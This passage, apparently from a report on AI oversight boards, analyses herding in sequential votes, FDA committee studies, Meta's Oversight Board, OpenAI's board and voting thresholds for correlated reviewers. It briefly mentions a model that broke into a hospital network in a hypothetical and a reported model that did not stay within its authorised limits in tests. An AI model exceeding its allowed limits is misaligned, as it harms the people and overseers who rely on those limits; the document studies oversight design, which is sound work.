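Everyone after Dev reasons the same way, so a 41-member board approves the dangerous model unanimously, even though about 70% of its members probably had evidence against it.

If Ben's evidence had contradicted Ana's, the two would have cancelled out. Assuming Ben still voted on his own evidence, Carla would then decide as if she were the first to speak. Each pair of members therefore starts a correct cascade 49% of the time (0.7²) and a wrong one 9% of the time (0.3²), and otherwise leaves the question open for the next pair. The table compares the accuracy of majority votes under the two procedures.

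| Members | Everyone votes at the same time | Members vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 84.5% |
| 41 | 99.6% | 84.5% |

Voting in turn makes a small board only slightly less accurate but wastes nearly all of a large board's evidence. It also makes unanimous votes misleading. A unanimous vote by 41 members with independent evidence is almost certainly right if they vote at the same time, but wrong about 16% of the time if they vote in turn, because it is then only as informative as the first two votes.

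The cascade depends on members revealing their votes but not their evidence. If Carla explained that her own test had found a danger, Dev could take that into account, and if every member did the same, the 41st would know what all the others had found. Real evidence also varies in strength, and a member who has watched a model break into a hospital's network will not approve it just because two colleagues did.

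Members can also follow earlier speakers to protect their reputations. *Information Aggregation in Debate* (2011) models experts who speak in turn and want to appear competent. Listeners later judge them by whether what they said turned out to be true, and nobody can prove what evidence they had. An expert who disagrees with several respected colleagues may expect them to be right, so she has a reason to repeat their view and withhold her own evidence. Boards therefore have a reason to be careful about letting their best-known member speak first.

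### What happened when drug committees stopped voting in turn

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. In 1999, the first person to vote on the painkiller Vioxx said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Members now vote at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and give their reasons afterwards.

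In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the FDA confirmed its switch from sequential to simultaneous voting, citing research on the risk of "momentum" when members vote in turn. It decided against secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. The switch lets researchers compare the two procedures in committees that otherwise do similar work.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. Members had all seen the same trial data and could agree without copying each other, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate herding from other reasons for agreement. The model uses the exact order of the votes and the later simultaneous votes.

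They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, in which the member would have voted the other way on her own evidence. That is roughly one vote per question on a committee of 12. The share is much lower than half because earlier votes change a member's mind only if they go against her own evidence and that evidence is fairly weak.

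Even this much herding can make a committee look far more certain than it is. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25% when favourable and unfavourable answers were equally likely to be correct at the outset. Voting at the same time gave more accurate results than voting in turn, especially when members' evidence was imprecise.

An estimated 55% of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members. An AI board that invites a specialist for a single case might therefore lose some of the benefit of her separate knowledge if she votes after the permanent members.

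The new procedure may also have improved the discussions before the vote. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou studied transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. They argue that members who vote at the same time have more reason to question their colleagues and find out what they know during the discussion, because they won't hear the others' votes and reasons before casting their own.

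The transcripts fit this explanation. After the change, the share of questions that members addressed to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. Members also covered a wider range of subjects, which Chan and Markou measured by how much the members' words differed in meaning. This wider range accounted for just over half of the drop in unanimous votes, and the rest of the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

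Newham and Midjord's figure for herding may therefore be somewhat too high. They seem to model members as equally well informed under both procedures. If members who voted in turn also asked fewer questions, some of the agreement that looks like herding could have come from poorer discussions.

Chan and Markou also looked for signs that the committees' recommendations had improved. They followed drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved.

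| Later problem | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted together |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug approved without the FDA's strongest type of warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. But problems had less time to emerge in drugs from later meetings. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not. They also could not count wrongly rejected drugs, because a rejected drug has no safety record on the market.

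All the committees changed their procedure at the same time, so none kept the old one for comparison. The FDA also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in this period. Chan and Markou's results on discussion and unanimity held up when they compared only the three years before and after the change. This makes a slow trend a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other changes in 2007.

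Canen and Iaryczower estimate from their model that deliberation significantly increases these committees' accuracy. But discussion does not remove every effect of shared training. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making* examined 37 meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices. Members from similar medical specialties tended to use similar language, and members who used similar language tended to vote alike. Three security engineers on an AI oversight board could likewise offer much the same interpretation of the evidence.

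### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people estimate numbers better when they see others' estimates. To see why both results are possible, suppose a model can break into 8 of 100 test networks, and five board members estimate that number as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8.

| How members revise | New estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody revises | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 4.4 |
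| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 3.2, 3.7, 4.2, 4.7, 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Everyone except the most accurate member moves halfway to the average | 3.2, 3.7, 4.2, 4.7, 8 | 4.8 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the member who said 2 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5 | 3.2 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the member who said 8 | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 8 | 6.2 |

If everyone moves equally towards the average, the members agree more but the average is just as wrong. Lorenz and colleagues found much the same in a 2011 study. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as ones about Swiss geography and crime, and let some of them see other people's answers before revising their own. These students' answers became more alike but no more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident.

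A group's average estimate improves if accurate people change their estimates little while others move towards them. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found this in a 2017 study of 1,360 people in groups of 40. In some groups, each person saw the estimates of four others, and everyone had equal influence. These groups became more accurate because people with better initial estimates revised them less. In other groups, everyone saw the estimate of one central person. The average moved towards that estimate and became more or less accurate depending on where the estimate lay, as in the last two rows of the table.

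The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because nobody was central in the Zurich groups either. Group size may be part of the reason. The Zurich groups had only 12 members, so random errors could easily have hidden a slight tendency for accurate people to change their answers less.

It also matters whether people answer alone before they discuss a question. In a study published in 2018, Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial answers.

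People in these groups could share reasons and relevant facts as well as numbers. The groups worked separately, so a persuasive mistake in one could not spread to the others. A panel of 40 could imitate this by dividing into eight groups of five and comparing their conclusions. But the comparison would not reveal a mistake in a test report that all 40 had read.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to votes on whether to approve a model. An average can improve a little when one accurate person sticks to their estimate, but the outcome of a vote changes only if enough people switch sides. In Stasser and Titus's groups, this almost never happened once a majority had formed.

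### Does publishing the discussion help?

Members may prepare better if they know that outsiders will read what they say, but they may also be less willing to question a colleague or admit doubt. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied both effects in the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. In 1993, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish full transcripts of the committee's meetings with a delay of about five years. Many members had not previously known that recordings of the meetings still existed.

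Hansen and colleagues used software to identify the subjects members discussed, and compared how newer and more experienced members responded to the change. They expected newer members to react more strongly because those members had more of a reputation to build. After the change, newer members drew on more economic data and covered more topics when discussing the state of the economy. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, newer members engaged less with their colleagues and were more inclined to conform.

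Newer members' remarks also had more influence on what others later talked about, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefits of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. But the study did not test whether the committee's interest rate decisions improved. An AI board that published its transcripts might similarly get better-prepared members who argue less with each other. It would also have to redact commercial secrets and details that could help attackers, so outsiders might not see the evidence behind the most important arguments.

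### AI systems as mediators

A language model could help members learn what their colleagues know, or merely help them agree. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system that reads people's written opinions on a political question, drafts a statement for the group and revises it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

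These were mostly questions about values, such as what the government should do, so greater agreement may have been a success in itself. On a question of fact, greater agreement is a success only if the group moves towards the right answer. In the invented case of the crashed tests, a mediator that drafted a statement acceptable to all five members might leave out Ana's information because only she had mentioned it. The mediator would be more likely to uncover that information if it privately asked each member for facts missing from the laboratory's report.

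## How have AI oversight boards done so far?

Nobody can yet say how often AI oversight boards decide correctly, because they have made few decisions that outsiders can check against a standard set beforehand. The longest public record, from Meta's Oversight Board, is mostly about social media posts. The boards' records show more about what evidence they received, what companies let them decide and whether the companies complied.

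### Why the boards are hard to score

Committees make too few release decisions for their accuracy to be measured reliably. If a committee reviewed four models a year for five years and was right about 17 of the 20, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. If one model in ten is dangerous, the 20 would include only about two dangerous models, and a committee that stops only half of all dangerous models would still have a one-in-four chance of stopping both.

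Researchers may also never learn whether a board decided correctly. A dangerous model that was approved can go a year without causing an incident. A refused model never reaches the public, so a mistaken refusal goes unnoticed unless somebody keeps testing the model and publishes the results. When votes are secret, researchers see only the board's decision and can't tell whether 20 members reached it separately or 18 of them followed the other two.

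Even a clearly bad outcome may have little to do with the members' judgement. Perhaps they all came from one industry, nobody showed them the failed tests, or the company ignored their correct decision. Adding members or mixing their backgrounds might correct poor judgement or a lopsided membership, but it wouldn't help a board that the company doesn't consult.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

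Meta's Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has since issued more than 200 binding decisions on individual pieces of content and more than 300 recommendations. The Board had 21 members at its five-year mark and 20 in July 2026.

According to the Board's published decisions, a panel of five members prepares each ruling and a majority of the full Board approves it. The other 15 or so members judge a draft that already argues for one answer, so their approval is weaker evidence than 15 separate votes. They can still catch something the panel missed, such as the local meaning of a slogan.

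The rulings often describe a minority's view without naming the members who held it, so researchers can count the cases with a recorded disagreement but can't calculate how strongly any two members' votes correlate. The count would also leave out disagreements that members settled before the ruling was published.

The members of Meta's Oversight Board come from many countries but have a good deal in common. A founding member wrote in Just Security that Meta chose many of the first members, though the Board now recruits its own. The same member called for fewer lawyers, more people from outside North America and Europe, and more engineers, behavioural scientists and people harmed on the platforms. Lawyers from four continents who know how to apply a rule on incitement may still all misunderstand how a ranking algorithm spreads a post.

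This Board is easier to assess than most in one respect, because it compares Meta's decisions with standards that exist before it votes. These standards, Meta's published rules and international human rights law, still leave a lot to interpretation. In 2023, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta disagreed but complied, even though Cambodia might have blocked Facebook in response.

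Kenji Yoshino, the law professor who wrote the article with Lemos, discussed the case in a podcast, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). He is proud of the decision but called Meta's position "totally arguable". The case is good evidence that Meta obeys the Board when obeying is risky, but much weaker evidence that the Board was right, because informed people could read the same speech and rules and disagree.

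### What a high reversal rate measures

The Board has overturned Meta in most of the cases it has decided. This figure depends mainly on which cases the Board hears, so it is weak evidence of how often Meta gets things wrong or how good the Board is at finding mistakes.

A board's overturn rate depends on how it picks cases, even if it judges every case perfectly. Suppose a company makes the wrong decision on 5% of the posts that users appeal about. A perfect board will overturn 5% of the decisions it reviews if it picks appeals at random, but 90% if it looks for likely mistakes and nine in ten of the cases it picks are mistakes.

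We can write the reversal rate as

reversal rate = (share of chosen cases the company got wrong × chance of overturning a wrong decision) + (share it got right × chance of overturning a correct one)

The public sees only the total, which very different boards can produce.

| | Accurate board | Inaccurate board |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen cases the company got wrong | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions the board overturns | 100% | 90% |
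| Correct decisions the board overturns | 0% | 70% |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Cases the board decides correctly | 100% | 60% |

Many of the Board's cases also seem to have been easy. In the podcast, Yoshino said that a lot of the binding decisions concerned "knuckleheaded things that somehow flew under the wire", which anyone at Meta would have corrected if they had looked properly. His example was a post that urged transgender people to kill themselves, using a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, agreed that many cases are simple errors that Meta is happy to reverse. A board that gets these cases right may still do badly on hard ones, and its members' agreement on easy cases is weak evidence about whether their errors are independent.

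A better test would give the same random sample of appeals to two separate panels. If each appeal has a correct answer, at least one panel must be wrong whenever they disagree. Panels that disagreed on 20% of cases would have an average error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be higher, because both panels could agree on a wrong answer.

### Recommendations and the evidence behind them

Yoshino thinks the Board has achieved more through its recommendations than through its binding decisions. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This shows that Meta finds most of the advice acceptable, but companies are more likely to accept advice that is easy to carry out or that they already planned to follow. The Board may also leave out ideas that it expects Meta to reject.

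Some recommendations had effects that the Board or Meta could measure. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, describes a dispute over an Iranian protest slogan that literally wishes death on the country's leader. The Board argued that protesters used it to mean "down with Khamenei". After Meta allowed the slogan, posts containing it rose by 29% on the Instagram accounts and pages that the analysis tracked. This confirms that the policy changed what people could post, but judging whether it was the right policy would require checking how many of the additional posts were real threats.

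In another recommendation, which is easier to judge, the Board identified a factual mistake that Meta's software was making repeatedly. The software was removing posts that raised awareness of breast cancer because they contained nudity, which Meta's rules allow for that purpose. After the Board objected, Meta introduced software that sent an additional 1,000 such posts to human reviewers over 28 days instead of removing them automatically.

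The Board has been less successful at finding out what Meta doesn't tell it. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave posts by high-profile users extra reviews before removing them, so harmful posts could stay up for days or longer. The public learned of the programme from a whistleblower. The Board then investigated and made 32 recommendations, and Meta admitted to "a lack of governance". The Board's twenty members had varied backgrounds, but that could not have helped them correct a problem nobody had shown them.

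Outside evidence sometimes fills such a gap. At the Board's request, Meta hired a consultancy to examine whether it moderated posts about Israel and Palestine fairly. The consultancy found that Meta's actions in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, partly because Meta lacked staff with the right language skills. But Meta has not published the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, although the Board has asked it to. Without that data, nobody outside Meta, including the Board, can tell whether the mistakes in the Board's cases are typical.

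### Meta's money and the changes of January 2025

Meta has given the Board $280 million over five years, according to PC Gamer's *Meta-funded regulator for AI disinformation on Meta's platform comes under fire*. The money goes through a trust, and Meta can't take back what it has already committed, even if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to provide more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and might stop it after 2028. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board.

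It is hard to tell whether this dependence affects decisions. Researchers could study bias on US drug committees by comparing members who had ties to a company with colleagues who had none. They can't make that comparison on Meta's Board, because every member's pay comes from the same company. The Board's frequent reversals of Meta's decisions don't settle the question, because correcting an obvious error does Meta almost no harm. Rulings that would do it serious harm, like the one on Hun Sen, are more informative, but there are few of them.

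The Board's clearest failure was its lack of authority. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and relax rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. Meta did not consult the Board first, and one of the Board's co-chairs said the changes came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checking organisations and other groups called on all the Board's members to resign, arguing that Meta should not be able to hide its disregard for human rights behind a board with no real power.

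The members stayed, and that April they criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without any sign that it had considered their effect on human rights (Milmo, 2025, *Meta's moderation changes were too hasty, oversight board says*). Meta later asked the Board for advice on introducing Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, in other countries, but by then it had already made its main decision.

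This episode shows that binding power over individual posts doesn't give a board control over the rules that decide millions of other cases. It doesn't show that the members judged badly, since nobody asked them to judge, or that they were too few or too alike, since a board of any size would have had the same problem.

### Should AI developers copy the model?

Several members of the Board think AI companies should set up something similar. Yoshino and Lemos argue that effective oversight requires independent and representative overseers, standards that the company can't change at its convenience, and published decisions with reasons. They want members to have fixed, staggered terms and secure funding, and to be removable only for good cause. They also want companies to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation.

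By these criteria, they find Anthropic's Trust innovative but far too secretive. They object to its unpublished governing agreement, its trustees' one-year terms and shareholders' poorly understood powers to override it. They also repeat a criticism by Suzanne Nossel, another member of Meta's Board, that the "constitution" Anthropic has written for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her time on the Board to assess what AI oversight would need.

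In October 2026, the Oversight Board wrote an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board argued that an oversight body must have diverse members, not work in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees, according to a summary by Sina Finance (2026).

These proposals deal fairly well with authority and with who gets a seat. They are weaker on how members get evidence, which matters more for AI models than for posts. Members of Meta's Board can look at a disputed post and judge it for themselves, but members assessing whether a model can break into a hospital's network will probably depend on tests run by the developer or its contractor. One faulty report could therefore mislead members from 20 countries.

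Other campaigners have focused on this problem. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance from July to October 2026. Two are mainly about outside evaluators and what would make their findings credible. All four treat independent oversight as essential, although different groups wrote them separately and few people signed more than one. Pielemeier sees this lack of overlap as a sign of poor coordination. It also makes the groups less likely to have copied each other, although they may all have been reacting to the same news.

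A board could review every major model an AI developer releases, because there are few of them, whereas Meta's Board can hear only a tiny fraction of disputes. The AI board's refusal rate would then not depend on which cases it picked, an advantage that supporters of applying Meta's approach to AI could make more of. Cost would also be less of an obstacle. Meta's $280 million comes to somewhat over $1 million per binding decision if we attribute all of it to those decisions. That amount would be absurd for ordinary posts but small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

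Critics doubt that the Board's experience prepares anyone for decisions about AI. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast, said it was easy to decide that a post calling for people's deaths should come down, but very hard to find people with the expertise to judge an AI agent that might replace thousands of workers within days. *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, by Bhattacharya, reports that Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, questioned whether the Board has the capacity and regional reach to identify harms from AI on a large scale.

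Another objection is that a private board makes a company look accountable and so helps it avoid regulation. Before he joined the Board, Yoshino worried about becoming a "heat shield" for Meta, but he says he has seen no evidence that the Board has slowed any law, including the European Union's Digital Services Act. This is somewhat reassuring, though nobody can observe how lawmakers would have acted without the Board.

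Yoshino's explanation of why other companies stayed away also gives a reason not to simply copy the Board for AI. He said that rivals saw the Board as Meta's own, worried about confidentiality and did not want Meta to get the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free. If the Board were starting today, he would want many companies to fund it. He doubts that rivals would join a body that one AI developer had already set up, so each developer might end up with its own. He expects little to happen without a crisis.

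The Board has tried to work with other companies. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that none had publicly shown interest as of July 2026. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* cited a source who said that some AI companies were privately open to the idea, but that Meta had so far declined to let the Board go ahead. Meta therefore influences the Board's budget and its ability to find other funders.

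### Advisory groups that companies and governments overruled

Google set up an eight-member outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and closed it within weeks. Critics had objected to the appointment of a conservative think-tank executive who they said was prejudiced against LGBT people and immigrants, according to Wade and Yokoi (2022). The council closed before it had a record of decisions, so we can't know from it whether members with such different politics would have judged AI systems well. Its closure does show that a dispute over membership can end a board before its members examine any evidence.

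The ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons, lasted longer and at first persuaded the company to rethink several projects. In 2022, Axon announced that it was developing drones armed with Tasers to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned, saying they had urged the company not to go ahead. They may have shared the same assumptions about policing, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right. But the board plainly had no authority to stop the project. Wade and Yokoi contrast Axon with the drug company Merck, which has to explain in writing when it rejects its ethics panel's advice.

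The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission in 2018 and 2019, was much larger. It had 52 members from industry, universities and civil society, and it published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, gave an account of how the guidelines were written in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He and a colleague had drafted a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens.

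According to Metzinger, the group's chair asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives then insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the text ended up referring to "critical concerns". Metzinger also complained that the group included only four ethicists.

If Metzinger's account is right, members with similar interests got their way despite the group's size and variety. But he was on the losing side, and his colleagues may have had better reasons than he acknowledged. Deciding what to ban is largely a choice between values, so the episode doesn't measure the group's accuracy. It also doesn't show that 52 members were too many, because a group of ten with the same share of industry representatives might have dropped the list just as quickly. The EU later banned some forms of social scoring in its AI Act.

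### OpenAI's small boards

OpenAI's board had only six directors in November 2023, when four of them voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Each of the four votes was decisive, because a three–three split would have left him in office. Days later one of the four, Ilya Sutskever, said he regretted his part in the decision. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman soon returned. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

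A small board could evidently act quickly and against a powerful executive. It had full legal authority to do so, but it could not make the decision last without staff support. A larger board would have faced the same employees, although with more members it might have foreseen their reaction.

It is unclear whether the decision to remove Altman was sound. In the podcast, Klonick described it as a reaction to his departure from OpenAI's public mission. A law firm's review for OpenAI's later board found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that worries about product safety had not caused the decision. Before the vote, the board had no set standard for when to remove a chief executive. The case is therefore a poor guide to how well six people would judge a dangerous model.

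A Lawfare article argued in October 2024 that independent safety committees don't work if they exist only at board level, and that companies also need people with real power over safety inside their teams. OpenAI had just made its Safety and Security Committee independent and given it the authority to delay releases, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. The committee's chair has since testified that it often asked for more evidence before deciding.

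According to Just Security, the committee's decisions are not public, and its existence did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, including from former employees. The members may have misjudged the risk, but they may also have lacked evidence or had no say in the decision.

Similar doubts apply when a company shelves a release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Outsiders can't tell from this alone whether the company's oversight committee ordered the decision, approved it or had no part in it. The decision would be strong evidence of the committee's authority if members stopped a release that executives wanted, but very little if they approved what executives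 had already decided. To judge whether the decision was sound, outsiders would also need to know what limit had been set for the model before testing began.

More companies may soon have committees of this kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US AI companies signed in September 2026, asks each company to have an independent board committee receive reports from internal and external evaluators, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The external reports could reveal faults in the company's own tests. But the commitments are voluntary, and a committee that receives reports may not have the power to stop a release.

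## Which voting rules and procedures help a correlated board?

A board can choose how many approvals a release needs, how much each vote counts and what members see before they vote. The voting rule determines how the board balances false approvals against false refusals, but no rule can add evidence that every member lacks. Procedures that give members separate evidence or protect them from pressure can make their votes more informative.

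### How many approvals should a release need?

Under a threshold rule, a board of *n* members approves a release if at least *k* of them vote for it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied such rules for project-screening committees whose members err independently. Raising *k* blocks more bad projects but also more good ones. They proved that the best *k* is higher when bad projects are more common or do more damage.

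Li and Hai combine these considerations in one number:

κ = (share of dangerous models × harm of a false approval) / (share of acceptable models × harm of a false refusal)

Raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 changes the outcome only when exactly *k* members approve. The higher threshold is better if exactly *k* approvals are less than κ times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. If each of the *n* members judges both types correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, this ratio is (*p*/(1 − *p*))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ. The best threshold is the smallest *k* for which the ratio is at least κ, or unanimity if no *k* meets that condition.

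The table applies this to a board of nine whose members each have a competence of 0.7.

| Harm of a false approval, compared with a false refusal | Approvals needed if 1 model in 10 is dangerous | Approvals needed if half are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 5 |
| 10 times | 5 | 6 |
| 100 times | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000 times | 8 | 9 |

Members don't need a precise figure for the harm, because six approvals is the best threshold for any κ between about 2.3 and 12.7. But they should agree on a rough figure before they see the test results, as they should for the safety limit.

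A larger board needs a smaller share of its members to approve. If κ is set so that a board of nine needs eight approvals, a board of 21 needs 14. Both votes have seven more approvals than refusals, and if members err independently, that margin is equally strong evidence on either board. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that if members are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to refuse a good one, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members improve. A fixed eight-ninths requirement would therefore become too strict as the board grew.

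The number of approvals an advisory board needs also depends on the person it advises. *Voting to Persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2022) models a decision-maker who sees how each member of a committee voted and then decides whether to change the status quo. The more cautious she is, the more agreement it takes to persuade her.

### Why unanimity protects less than it seems to

Requiring every member's approval is a strong safeguard when members' errors are independent. If nine independent members each wrongly approve 30% of dangerous models, all nine will approve the same one only about once in 50,000 cases. Li and Hai proved that positive correlation always raises this probability. The next table uses their common-factor model to compare independent errors with a latent correlation of 0.6.

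| Approvals needed | Dangerous models approved, independent errors | Dangerous models approved, correlated errors | Acceptable models approved, independent errors | Acceptable models approved, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 26% | 90% | 74% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.002% | 4.4% | 4% | 32% |

With correlated errors, unanimity still approves the fewest dangerous models, but it lets through one in 23. (These figures assume that members vote on their own evidence, which a unanimity rule can discourage.)

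When members' errors are correlated, there may be no approval threshold that does less harm than refusing every model. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and each false refusal counts as one unit of harm and each false approval as 100. Refusing every model causes 900 units of harm. If errors are independent, requiring six approvals out of nine reduces this to about 500. If they have a latent correlation of 0.6, even requiring unanimity causes about 1,050, so the board would do less harm by refusing every model until it had better evidence.

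*SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, also proves that enlarging a board can't by itself guarantee an error rate below a floor set by the correlation between members' errors.

Sending a model through several reviewers in turn has the same weakness. If any reviewer can stop the release, approval has to be unanimous. Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing in turn usually costs less than asking everyone at once, because later reviewers see only what earlier ones approved. But if the reviewers all rely on the same test, a mistake that gets past the first will probably get past the rest.

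Unanimous approval can be a warning sign. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and nine board members each approve 75% of acceptable models. For one dangerous model in ten, a faulty report leads all nine to approve. Each member approves 25% of the other dangerous models, and their errors are otherwise independent. After an 8–1 vote for approval, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 2,400. After a 9–0 vote, it is 57%, because the faulty report leads all nine members to approve 10% of dangerous models, while they unanimously approve only about 7.5% of acceptable ones.

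Li and Hai show that this can also happen in their model if members' errors are more closely correlated on dangerous AI models than on acceptable ones. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) had already shown that, with some patterns of correlation, one more vote to approve can change the most reliable rule's decision from approval to refusal. A real board would struggle to defend such a rule. It could instead respond to a unanimous vote by checking whether all its members relied on the same source.

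### An experiment with committees of language models

Li and Hai tested whether choosing the threshold in this way improves real decisions, using the same 174,384 votes from which they had estimated latent correlations. Twenty of their 28 language models were openly available and came from ten families, and companies offered the other eight through their own services. Each model voted four times on whether to approve or reject each of 1,557 items, which had known answers and covered four kinds of task.

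The latent correlation between openly available models from different families was nearly the same for good items (0.58) and bad ones (0.60). After Li and Hai adjusted for ability and type of task, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer was almost useless, because the model nearly always gave the same answer.

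Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models. They then formed committees of three to nine voters, chose a threshold for each committee and measured the results on the other half. They defined loss as the percentage of good items rejected plus κ times the percentage of bad items accepted, and repeated the procedure with values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

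| How they chose the threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From κ and the models' error rates, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From κ, the error rates and the correlations | 50.77 |

For comparison, ignoring the votes and either accepting or rejecting everything, whichever was cheaper at each κ, would give an average loss of 75.

About 82% of the improvement over majority rule came from taking costs and error rates into account. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by a further 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). It changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, and many of these changes must therefore have made little difference. The two steps together reduced the loss by about 20% for committees that included different models, but by only 2% for committees made up of a single model's repeated answers.

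Increasing the number of models from three to 25 lowered the loss by five to seven points on three of the tasks but raised it by 2.5 points on mathematics, where many of the smaller models scored close to chance.

Nobody appears to have tested this method on a human board. Li and Hai based their estimates for each task on about 200 items with known answers. A board reviewing four releases a year would take 50 years to collect that many. Their test items came from the same collections as the items they used for the estimates, whereas next year's AI models may fail in ways that last year's did not. The language models also voted without talking to each other or knowing the threshold. People may vote differently if they know that a release needs eight approvals out of nine rather than five.

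The cost-based threshold is easier to transfer than the full model because it needs only rough values for κ and the error rates. But the experiment tested no κ above 4, and κ is about 11 if one AI model in ten is dangerous and a false approval does 100 times as much harm as a false refusal.

### Giving better judges more weight

A board could also count some votes more than others. If errors are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule weights each member's vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is their competence. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982, according to *Ranking of weighted majority rules*, and Shapley and Grofman's paper contains the same result.

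The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that the member is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the board can add up the weights on each side. A member with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and one with a competence of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker members to outvote one of the stronger.

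Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives an example with two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three weaker members who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one expert, but a weighted majority is right 92.7% of the time. The weaker members improve the weighted vote by deciding the outcome when the two experts disagree.

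The same weights can account for unequal harms. If each member judges dangerous models as accurately as acceptable ones, the board adds the weights of those who approve, subtracts the weights of those who refuse, and approves the model if the result is at least ln κ. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, when it is to follow a single expert, and when it lies between the two.

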